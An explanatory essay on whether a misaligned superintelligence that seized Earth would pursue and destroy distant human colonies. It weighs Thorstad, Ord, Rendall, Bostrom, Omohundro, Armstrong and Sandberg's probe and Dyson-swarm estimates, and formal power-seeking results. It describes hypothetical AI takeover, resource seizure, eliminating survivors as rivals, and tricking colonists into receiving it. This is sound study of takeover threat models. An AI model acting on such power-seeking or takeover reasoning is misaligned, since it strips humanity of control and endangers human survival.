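# Would a misaligned superintelligence pursue and eliminate distant human colonies?

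## What is being asked, and why does it matter for space colonies?

People who want to settle other worlds often give survival as the reason. While everyone lives on Earth, one event there can kill everyone. A self-sufficient settlement on Mars or around another star would leave some people alive. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring", and Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, has given survival as one of his main reasons for going to Mars. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) cites both, but doubts that settling space would protect us from the dangers that worry people most.

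Space colonies protect humanity from extinction only if disasters on different worlds are independent. Suppose that each of three inhabited worlds has a one-in-ten chance of losing its whole population in some period. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three die out is one in a thousand. If the only danger starts on Earth and always reaches the other two, the probability is still one in ten, so the extra worlds don't reduce the risk. If the danger can start on any of the three and always spreads, the probability rises to about 27 percent, so settling more worlds increases the risk.

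Asteroid impacts are almost perfectly independent risks, since a strike on Earth has no bearing on what hits Mars. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2019) gives the traditional estimate for an impact that ends humanity as about one in a hundred million per year. Pandemics are less independent because ships can carry infected people, though months of travel act as a quarantine. A superintelligent AI differs from both because it can plan. If it has overpowered everyone on Earth, it presumably also controls rockets that it could use to reach the colonies.

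*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times story by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), describes a lunch at SpaceX in about 2012 at which Elon Musk told Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, that he planned to colonise Mars to escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow and destroy humanity there too. According to the story, Musk had not considered this, was speechless, and soon invested in DeepMind. Hassabis gives a similar account in a Guardian interview, reposted in Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025). He remembers Musk wanting Mars "as a backup planet" and doubts that Musk had "thought much about AI at that point". Neither account explains why the machines would follow humans to Mars.

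Musk himself now counts AI among the dangers. In an interview that Tablet magazine released on 1 December 2026, he said that a natural cataclysm, a world war or AI out of control could bring humanity to the edge of extinction, and he called for stores of knowledge on the Moon and Mars, according to Life.ru's *Запасной план для цивилизации* (2026), a Russian news report. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of parts of the conversation, he adds deep space to the list of sites. He also guesses that machine intelligence may come to exceed biological intelligence millions of times over, and hopes that a superintelligent AI would protect people. An archive is much more modest than a colony, since it would not keep anyone alive.

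### The terms

A *misaligned superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than all of humanity together, whose goals conflict with what people want, and which has taken power. In a *takeover*, misaligned AI seizes effectively all power from humans. A *colony* is a human settlement away from Earth that can survive without supplies from it. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, also requires self-sufficiency, and cites an estimate that a Mars colony able to feed a million people would take at least a hundred years to build. No self-sufficient colony exists yet. The question assumes that the superintelligence could reach and overpower a colony, so the dispute is about its reasons for doing so or not doing so.

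Nearly every argument about those reasons relies on two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that the system pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to ends, which does not determine the ends. The usual example is a superintelligence that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe. If the thesis is right, high intelligence alone does not show that a system will come to value human life. But the thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how common they are. Ćirković argues that a spaceship maximiser would easily beat a paperclip maximiser in a contest, so we should not expect all possible goals to turn up equally often. That is fair, but colonists would still be at risk, since a spaceship maximiser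 would also have a use for the metal in their colony.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that systems with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better with more energy and matter, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. An observer who does not know a system's goal can therefore still guess at some of its conduct. People matter to such a system because they occupy useful material and could interfere with its goal. Both reasons apply even to an *indifferent system*, one that places no value, positive or negative, on whether people live. The claim alone does not establish how strong these reasons are at the distance of Mars or another star.

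### The time of perils

Colonies also come up in a debate about whether humanity has a long future. Sagan thought that a civilisation that gains great technical power goes through a dangerous period and either perishes or learns to limit itself. Thorstad turns this into the *time of perils hypothesis*, the hypothesis that existential risk (the risk of extinction or some equally permanent ruin) will stay high for several centuries but fall to a low level if humanity survives them.

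A simple model, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Toby Ord and from Thomas Adamczewski, shows why the drop in risk matters so much. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 percent per century, this is 4*v*; at 0.1 percent, it is nearly 1,000*v*. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *v*, whatever *r* is, because if the world stays dangerous, the people it saves will probably not last long anyway.

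Reducing extinction risk now is worth much more if the risk will soon fall. Thorstad sets the risk at 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that, and finds that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth sixteen centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Anyone who believes both that extinction is likely now and that preventing it is overwhelmingly important therefore needs a mechanism that greatly reduces the risk soon.

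Settling other worlds is one of the proposed ways to end the perils. Thorstad agrees that it would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but he points out that these are a small part of the risk. Ord estimates the risk over the next century at one in ten thousand from natural causes, one in a thousand from climate change, and one in six from all existential risks together. Removing natural and climate risk would therefore reduce the total by less than one percent. People who give such high estimates attribute most of the rest to engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. On AI, Thorstad asks whether a machine that controls all life on Earth would find itself "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He allows that the scenario has some probability, and he accepts from Ćirković that a civilisation spread over many light years might have years of warning. But that protection is millennia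 away, too late to end the perils quickly.

His rhetorical question about the Martians concerns the system's ability to reach Mars. It is a good reply to someone who thinks the system would try and fail, but not to someone who thinks it would have no reason to try.

### Can a colony cut itself off?

Ord does not rely on colonies. In *The Precipice* (2020) he writes that disease, war and tyranny are somewhat correlated across planets, so trouble on one makes trouble on the others more likely. He puts unaligned artificial general intelligence in a smaller class of risks that are "almost completely correlated", along with vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Matthew Rendall quotes the passage in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), a critique of Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ord's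 claim is a judgement about likelihoods, not the result of a model. The pairing with vacuum collapse is also a little odd, because a collapsing vacuum would spread regardless, whereas an AI's spread would depend on its goals.

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett takes a more hopeful view of dispersal in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024). A great filter is an obstacle that stops almost all life from becoming a civilisation that others could detect, which would explain why searches for signals from the stars have found none. Garrett proposes that superintelligent AI is that obstacle, that it typically arrives before a civilisation has a stable presence on several planets, and that technical civilisations therefore last less than 200 years. He recommends regulating AI and also moving quickly to settle other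 planets. Settling other planets for this reason makes sense only if people on one planet can outlast an AI that destroyed those on another, which Ord denies. Garrett's evidence, the lack of detected signals, does not show which of them is right. It may even count against his own hypothesis, since an AI that outlived its makers and kept expanding might be as easy to detect as they were.

Rendall agrees with Ord about vacuum collapse but thinks he may be wrong about AI. A misaligned AI can travel between worlds as information, at the speed of light, but only if someone receives it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or specifically to preserve humanity, and they might refuse all contact. Rendall admits that such controls would be imperfect, and that a superintelligence might be very good at tricking people into tuning in. He still expects some colonies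 to avoid contact, perhaps by using their own superintelligent systems to block it, and thinks others might give up or lose modern technology. With enough settlements, only a few would need to survive for humanity to have a long future.

In the first reply, a commenter called titotal raised the weak point by asking why an AI that was out to kill people would need a receiver at all, when an automated killer probe is far easier to send a long way than a human colony. Rendall answered that wiping out hermit settlements would take "a strange set of motives", and that a colony able to see a probe coming might well have the advantage in defending itself. Titotal granted that motive was important but did not think distance would help much, because other worlds are harsher than Earth, which makes colonies there more fragile, and a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Whether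 silence also removes the AI's motive to attack is a separate question that depends on what the AI fears from survivors.

Two other replies question the case for dispersal. Kai Williams doubted that a colony could survive without technology at or above the present level. That weakens Rendall's case for low-technology survivors, since people on Mars would need machines to supply their air. JordanStone argued that every additional settlement is another place where somebody might build something fatal, so spreading out could raise the total risk. This is the 27 percent case calculated above, and it applies only if what one settlement builds reaches all the others.

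The distances themselves give some idea of how much protection there is to be had.

| Place | Distance from Earth | Radio signal, one way | Spacecraft of the present kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 9 months |
| Pluto | 4.3 to 7.5 billion km | 4 to 7 hours | about 10 years |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.2 light years | 4.2 years | about 75,000 years |

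Ćirković calls the delays inside the solar system "rather trivial" and compares those to the nearer stars with the delays that ancient empires lived with. He counts this in favour of settlement because colonies could stay in touch, but short delays would help an attacker equally. The 75,000 years in the table assume the speed of Voyager 1, the probe now leaving the solar system. At a tenth of the speed of light, the same trip would take a little over forty years. A colony could exist there only if some ship had made the journey in a tolerable time, and a ship that can carry settlers can also carry a probe, which needs no food or air. Distance therefore gives a colony time, but it stops a pursuer only if the pursuer is unable or unwilling to wait.

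### Three ways a colony could end

Arguments about whether a misaligned superintelligence would come to a distant colony often fail to distinguish three reasons it might do so, and the colony's prospects differ a good deal depending on the reason.

A misaligned superintelligence might have human extinction as one of its goals, in which case a colony of twelve on a worthless rock would be as much a target as a city. Titotal suggested calling such systems "extinctionist" because it seemed very unlikely that every misaligned AI would hunt down tiny remnants of humanity. The orthogonality thesis allows for such a goal, but instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect it, since hating people is not useful for achieving most other goals.

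A misaligned superintelligence might destroy a distant colony to remove a threat. Even if it were indifferent to humans, it could conclude that survivors would one day build a *rival AI*, a second superintelligence able to contest its control. The strength of this motive depends on what the colonists could do, now or in a few centuries, and on how many resources the system would need to stop them without killing them.

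A colony could also be destroyed as a side effect, without being targeted. If the system dismantled Mars for material, or surrounded the Sun with collectors that blocked its light, the colonists would die. Refusing radio contact or being harmless would not protect them. Titotal similarly argued that a system needing to turn all available resources into computing power would have the same reason to take the island of the isolated Sentinelese in the Indian Ocean as to take a colony on Pluto.

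## Why would a system indifferent to people take the worlds they live on?

If instrumental convergence holds, nearly any goal would give a superintelligence some use for a colony's planet or its sunlight. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) lists these resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work).

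His standard example is a robot that cares only about winning games of chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) he explains that it would benefit from more computing power, and from money for books and tutors, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks. It has the same reason to expand beyond Earth, because "most resources are ultimately in space". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, shares the idea but thinks the word "drive" is misleading, since it suggests an urge. We would not normally say that people have a drive to fill in tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. A system could likewise dismantle a planet because doing so served its goals, without having any urge to do it.

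A system that has already taken power and has no competitors could still have reason to keep acquiring resources, even though it would not need wealth for status, as people partly do. Bostrom argues that the worth of resources depends on what technology can do with them, and that a mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster thought, backup copies and stronger defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, estimates that the *reachable resources*, all the matter and energy that probes sent from the solar system could ever get to, would support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, equivalent to 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. The argument is weaker for a goal that a small amount of resources would satisfy, and *Instrumental Divergence*,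 by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, uses decision theory to question how many goals lead to this sort of acquisition.

### Why the size of space does not protect anyone

A system indifferent to people would have reason to leave inhabited worlds alone if it had to choose where to get its resources, because the asteroids, the giant planets and other stars hold vastly more than Earth or Mars. People often cite this abundance as a reason to expect that we would be spared, but a system that could use all of these places would not have to choose between them.

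A system that can use only one place picks the one with the largest net gain in resources, so it leaves Mars alone as long as Jupiter offers more. A system that can use every place takes each one that yields more resources than using it would consume, regardless of what other places offer. Machines that build copies of themselves bring a superintelligence close to this second condition, because work on one planet doesn't keep machines away from another for long. A system indifferent to people therefore has reason to leave a world alone only if using it would consume more than it yields, or if something else on that world is valuable to the system.

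A system indifferent to people might still spare their worlds for other reasons, such as trade or study. Trade is poor long-term protection, as the history of horses suggests. Their numbers fell steeply once cars did their work better, and many of those that remain are kept because some people enjoy having them. Humans would be useful as workers only until the system could make better workers out of the same material. A system that values information might delay destroying a living planet, which holds the results of billions of years of evolution. But it could finish its research, or keep a record that takes up much less room than a planet. A young colony would also have less to study than Earth, since most of its biology would have come from there.

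In other respects the argument is weaker for a colony than for Earth. Earth's living matter could be used as fuel, but Mars has no forests. The colonists' bodies would add almost nothing, since a million people weigh about 70,000 tonnes and Mars weighs roughly 10 quadrillion times as much. If the system came for resources, it would take the ground the colonists live on and the sunlight that falls on it.

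### How a colony would die without being a target

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) contains the best worked-out plan for taking a star's light. The paper argues that an advanced civilisation could easily spread between galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that we see no aliens. The first step in spreading is to build a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of collectors around a star that captures most of its light.

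"Eternity in Six Hours" calculates how long automated machines would take to dismantle Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels. The machines mine the planet, launch the material into orbit and turn half of it into mirrors, which beam power back to the mine. The calculation assumes that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that each batch of mirrors takes five years to come into service. On those assumptions, each round multiplies the collecting area several hundredfold, so about six rounds are enough. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. Half of the planet spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

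Earth, the Moon and Mars orbit outside that sphere. Their daylight would hardly change for most of the construction period and then fail within a few years. They might not freeze, because the collectors would shed waste heat as infrared, some of which might reach them. But crops and ordinary solar panels cannot run on that infrared. The system could leave a gap for Mars, which catches less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's light, but if it were indifferent to people it would have no reason to give up even that much.

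A Mars colony with nuclear reactors and lamps might survive without sunlight, but it could not survive the dismantling of the planet. Pulling Mars apart against its own gravity would take about 4.9 × 10³⁰ joules, or three and a half hours of the Sun's entire output. At the efficiencies that Armstrong and Sandberg assume for Mercury, it would take a little over four days of that output. Heat and logistics would surely stretch the job well beyond that, but energy would not be the obstacle. Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm needs less than a thousandth of the planets' combined mass, so it would not require Mars. Mars is at risk if the system has further uses for matter, as the resource argument implies.

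Colonists around another star are safe from what happens to the Sun, but only until a superintelligence wants their own star or planet. A probe that arrived there would find starlight and the rock to build collectors for it, the same resources that made the solar system useful.

### What expansion would cost

Whether a machine would reach a distant colony depends largely on the resources needed to send it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume self-copying machines, often called von Neumann probes. Such a machine lands on an asteroid, makes more of itself from local material, and then builds whatever it was sent to build. They assume the part that must arrive intact weighs 30 grams, and defend this by comparing it to an acorn, which weighs one gram and contains all it needs to grow into an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas based on very cautious assumptions.

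Fixed launchers near the Sun would accelerate the probe, so it doesn't need fuel for that. The fuel it needs to stop makes up nearly all of its mass. The table gives the energy needed to send probes to every galaxy within reach, and the time a Dyson swarm would take to supply it. The times assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power and that the launchers waste half of it.

| Means of braking | Launch mass of one probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes sent to each | Total energy | Time needed |
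|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| None, for the most distant galaxies | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 9.1 × 10²⁸ J | 24 minutes |

The six hours in the paper's title refer to the fusion case. Recalculation confirms the totals, though the paper has some small errors. It prints the energy of the one-kilogram probe ten times too high but uses the right value in the total, and it gives one distance in megaparsecs instead of gigaparsecs. Its galaxy counts are also about a tenth higher than its stated distances and densities imply. These errors matter little because the true uncertainty is far larger. With the 500-tonne machine in place of the 30-gram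 one, the times become 750 to 11,400 years.

A moving body has kinetic energy (γ − 1)*mc*², where *m* is its mass, *c* is the speed of light, and γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) grows with its speed *v*. At half the speed of light, γ is 1.155, so a one-tonne probe carries 0.155 × 1,000 kg × 9 × 10¹⁶ m²/s², or about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules. Humanity now uses that much energy in a little over a week. The Sun, at 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, emits that much in 36 billionths of a second.

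Losses in the collectors and launchers multiply this by six, to about 0.2 millionths of a second of the Sun's output. Braking takes much more energy. To slow one tonne to a stop from half the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket needs a launch mass of about 670 tonnes, and their fission rocket needs about a million. Launching the fission version would take 0.04 seconds of the Sun's whole output, or a quarter of a second with the losses included.

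A swarm around a star like the Sun would recover even the quarter-second of solar output as soon as it was running. One around Proxima Centauri, which is several hundred times dimmer, would need a few minutes. Compared with the energy a swarm would go on to collect, *c* in the test above is close to zero, even though the system would have to wait years or millennia for the return. This holds only for a system that already has a swarm. Without one, the fusion-braked probe would take about sixteen years of humanity's present energy use before any losses, so travel to the stars would take a small share of the system's energy only after large-scale construction near the Sun. A colony on Mars is therefore likely to be in danger before one at another star.

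A year before these estimates, Bostrom concluded more generally that a system only has to build and launch one working self-copying probe to gain a large part of the universe, so expansion can be worthwhile even if the extra resources bring only a small benefit. He expects a sphere of machinery to grow at some fraction of light speed until the expansion of the universe puts everything else out of reach. According to Aeon's *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not*, a sphere that started growing today would take in galaxies at a rising rate for about 19 billion years.

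### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody has built a self-copying probe, a planet-sized mine or a launcher that can accelerate probes to half the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering: asking what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. They name two weak points, the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe, and on their estimate of the dust, about one probe in 31 would survive the longest trip. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of the dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it from 40 to about 7 × 10¹⁴ for each of the farthest galaxies.

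This is a serious problem for the intergalactic plan but a much smaller one for an attack on a colony. Nearly all the figures that seem doubtful are for distances of billions of light years, and any colony people could found in the next few thousand years would be within a few hundred light years. The settlers' arrival would have shown that machinery can survive the trip. Dust is thicker inside the Milky Way than between galaxies, but a probe can travel more slowly or carry a shield.

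The lack of signals from the stars, which Garrett blames on AI, is harder to reconcile with the resource argument. Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us at half the speed of light if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99 percent of light speed and with a start five billion years ago, the number is 388 million. If superintelligent systems arise often and nearly all of them expand, one of them should be here. The resource argument can still hold if such systems are extremely rare, or if they are here and hiding, which Armstrong and Sandberg think would be fairly easy. But a critic can say that they arise and stay at home. The evidence doesn't settle the question, and it is weaker than it looks, because people could only exist in a region that nobody had already used up.

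### Which worlds would come first

The reply that space is big is partly right, because machines are scarce at the start and one sent to a poor site can't work at a good one. For a while, then, *c* has to include whatever the same machine would have produced elsewhere, and the system would begin with the places that give the quickest return. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan that is Mercury, which is rich in metal and close to the Sun. This scarcity determines when the system takes a place, and it fades as the machines multiply.

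Distance adds less delay than in older accounts of space settlement, where colonists hop from star to star and reach a remote world only after all the worlds before it. Armstrong and Sandberg propose probes that go directly to their targets. The probes would leave for other galaxies first, because the expansion of the universe is carrying those out of reach, and then for every star in the Milky Way at almost the same time. At half the speed of light, a probe would reach a colony twenty light years away about forty years after launch.

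A head start may not help the settlers much either. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a ship carrying couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes, which limits its acceleration. If it travels at five percent of light speed to a star twenty light years away, the trip takes 400 years. A probe launched at half the speed of light at any time in the first 360 years would arrive before the ship.

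Under the resource argument, colonies have the best prospects on sites that hardly anything would want. A poor site close to a star would still be at risk, because a swarm around that star would darken the good and bad sites together. A settlement on a small icy body far from any star, with its own nuclear power, would lose nothing when the stars went dark. The system could find the same ice and rock in easier places, so it might not come for a very long time. A delay of ten thousand years would cover about four hundred generations. We can't work out the length of the delay from the argument, and the protection could run out, since Bostrom expects resources to keep getting easier to acquire as technology improves. Until then, an indifferent system would have no reason to hurry there because of the colonists, unless it worried about what they might build.

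## Do formal results on power-seeking show it would want every reachable world?

Several authors have tried to prove that agents with very different goals would all seek resources or power. Their proofs are useful here mainly because a proof requires explicit assumptions. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built the model closest to the colony question, partly to answer the objection that resources in space are abundant.

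### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a finite number of regions, each in some state. At each time step, the system divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each, limited by the resources it has sent there. The action and the region's current state determine its next state and the resources that come back. The system chooses when to stop. It scores each region's final state by its own goal and follows the plan with the highest total score across regions.

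In the model, resources can be anything that makes more actions possible, including technology. The model can also represent space travel by assuming that the system can't affect a remote region until it has spent the resources needed to get there. A system is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. It may still have a use for the region, because resources extracted there can help it elsewhere.

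The proofs rely on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources put into it and some extra. Suppose the system is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch. If the lunch uses only resources that the system's best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan takes something from the region, though a plan that leaves the region alone may score just as well. The main theorem shows that if the extra resources make possible a plan elsewhere that beats everything the system could do without them, then every best plan takes something from the region. Another theorem shows that a system that cares a little about the region will still take something from it if the gain elsewhere is larger than the greatest difference the region's state could make to the system's score.

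Suppose a system wants only to calculate digits of pi, and it does all its calculating near the Sun, where it has 100 units of energy. Each unit is enough to calculate a billion digits, which counts as one point. A colony lives on a resource-poor planet around another star. Reaching the planet and setting up machines uses 2 units, and stripping it sends 5 units home. The system scores 100 if it ignores the planet and 100 − 2 + 5 = 103 if it strips it, so every best plan includes the planet. If the planet returned only 1 unit, the total would be 99 and the system would stay away.

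If there is also a rich, empty planet that takes the same 2 units to use and returns 1,000, the system scores 1,098 by using only that planet and 1,101 by using both. The colony's planet still adds 3 points, so in this model abundance elsewhere doesn't remove the reason to use it.

The theorems guarantee less than they may appear to, since "takes something" could mean a single mine. Suppose the system can leave the colonists their valley and still get 4 units from the rest of the planet. We can then compare an indifferent system with one that values the colony's survival at 1.5 points.

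| What the system does with the colony's planet | Energy for calculating | Score if indifferent | Score if the colony's survival is worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 100 | 100 | 101.5 |
| Strips all of it | 103 | 103 | 103 |
| Strips all but the valley | 102 | 102 | 103.5 |

The indifferent system strips the planet of everything. The other system also takes resources from it, as the theorem requires, but its best plan keeps the colonists alive.

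Benson-Tilsen and Soares have their own example, the Bit Universe, in which an indifferent system uses up a region almost completely. Every region is a string of 0s, 1s and Xs. The system can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If the region it is indifferent to has 8 usable digits and the other regions contain at least 8 zeros, every best plan burns all 8 digits or all but one. If the other regions had only 3 zeros, 3 units of energy would turn them all into 1s, and some of the best plans would leave 5 of the 8 digits alone. So an indifferent system has reason to use up the whole region only if it still has a use for the energy, which a limited goal might not provide.

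The model counts only the final state, so resources from a distant world are worth as much if they arrive after ten thousand years as if they arrive tomorrow. By the formal definition, a cheap lunch must give back its inputs at every step, but a probe burns fuel now and repays it decades later. We can get around this by making one step long enough to cover the whole trip and harvest, but that works only because the model doesn't penalize delay. A system that valued later resources less would compare the 2 units it uses today with the discounted value of the 5 units it gets later.

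If its goal always gains from more energy and it doesn't mind waiting, the system in the model reaches even poor and distant worlds, however small their net yield. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that no real computer could search every plan for the best one. They claim only that a powerful system approximating that search would very likely strip the region too, if it could work out how.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds the conclusion about indifferent systems plausible but not new. As an example of indifference, he says he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The importance of each region in the Bit Universe is a number that someone has put in, and he would expect human designers to give a high number to the region where people live. Resources would then flow towards people. He adds that designers could also cap the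 system's utility, make it averse to risk, or penalise any act that people would probably judge catastrophic.

This is a good objection to using the model to predict that AI will be dangerous. It has less force here, because the question assumes a misaligned system that has already taken power, so its designers have failed to make it give enough weight to people's region. But part of the objection still applies, since a misaligned system could also have capped utility or be averse to risk.

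### Counting the goals that favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) asks what would be best for most goals, without assuming a particular one. Its agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward at each state it visits. A reward function, which lists the reward for each state, represents the agent's goal. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

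They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. For each reward function *R*, let *V*(*s*) be the highest total that the agent could collect starting from state *s*. Then

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average runs over the possible reward functions. The subtraction removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't change, and the factor in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

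In their small example, the agent stands at a junction and can shut itself down, go left or go right. Each room has two spots. The agent can stay in only one of them in the left room, but in either one in the right room. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number, because the agent can only get the shutdown reward. The right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. The left room has a power of about 0.58 for a very patient agent.

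Turner and colleagues count a claim as true for "most reward functions" if, whichever reward function they start with, shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way gives at least as many versions that support the claim as oppose it. In a simple case, the left room has only one spot and only the agent's final position matters. The agent can then end up in shutdown, in the left spot or in either of the two spots on the right. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Going right is best in 12 of them, going left in 6 and shutting down in 6.

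Turner and colleagues prove this in general. If the futures down one branch include a relabelled copy of all the futures down another, the larger branch has at least as much power for most reward functions. If the agent also has no other way to reach the states in either branch, the larger branch is the best choice at least as often. Shutdown usually leads to a single state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Extrapolating from these results, they conjecture but do not prove that very patient agents would tend to collect resources at the expense of other agents.

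Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the counting of states with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and from which it can never return. By the theorem, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then designers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they could reply that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states down a branch is a poor guide to what the agent will do, in the shutdown case too.

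Colonies raise a similar problem. Suppose that a patient system can strip a colony's planet now, or wait and later either strip it or leave it alone for good. If each of these three endings is equally likely to be the one the system likes best, waiting is the better first move in two cases out of three, because the system can still strip the planet later but can't bring the colony back. Now suppose that the planet's resources would let the system carry out any one of three projects that it otherwise couldn't. Stripping the planet now leads to three endings and waiting still leads to two, so stripping is better in three cases out of five. The theorem doesn't determine which set of endings is right. That depends on what the planet's resources make possible, which is the question that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model answers by assumption.

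The measure of power also gives little weight to each additional option once an agent has many. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that can go straight to any of *n* places and stay there has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1). A second place raises the figure from 0.50 to 0.67, while the 101st raises it by about 0.0001. By this measure, a resource-poor planet would add almost nothing to the power of a system that already controlled a star. But the measure is an average over all goals, so it doesn't show that for some goals, such as computing digits of pi, the last planet can be worth as much as the first.

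Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A shuffled version of him would swap these values, but he doubts that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts creates many more shuffled versions that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, the count of shuffled reward functions indicates how an AI is likely to behave only if training picks goals roughly at random. Turner and colleagues do not model training, and they expect later work to extend their theory to systems that learn their behaviour.

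### Random desires and the bias towards certainty

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw. He imagines an agent, Sia, who gives every possible world, or complete way things could turn out, a number for how much she likes it. Before we know anything about her, we expect the same number for every world, and the actual number is as likely to be above that expectation by a given amount as below it by that amount. Learning the number for one world gives us no information about the number for another.

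In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. So there is a 50 percent chance that she prefers stripping a colony's planet to leaving it alone, whereas the pi-calculating system was certain to strip it. The difference comes entirely from their goals. More energy always helps the pi-calculating system, but Sia may like the world in which the colony lives, for reasons nobody could guess, or may dislike interrupting what she is doing to launch a probe.

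Once she has three or more acts to choose from, she is somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The value to her of an act with one certain result is a single random number, which could be very high or very low. The value of an act with ten equally likely results is the average of ten random numbers, which tends to be close to the middle. An act whose value has a wider spread is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. When the random numbers follow a bell curve, the spread is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the act's results, which is 1 for a certain result, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.32 for ten equally likely results.

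The bias can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. He also proves that in any choice among three acts, each has at least a 25 percent chance of being chosen. It isn't clear whether this bias would favor attacking a distant colony or leaving it alone. Sending a probe across twenty light years is a gamble because it might fail. Leaving a million people to develop on their own for centuries is also a gamble, and killing them might make the future easier to predict.

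Gallow finds two more biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that leave more choices for later. He finds none towards survival, better technology or more resources as such. An act that opens up more choices also makes the result less predictable, so the bias towards more choices can conflict with the one towards predictable results. When commenters on a draft raised such a case, Gallow answered that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

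He also warns that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that the costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low has already assumed something about its desires. By the same reasoning, the energy cost of an interstellar probe is tiny only to a system that measures its losses in energy.

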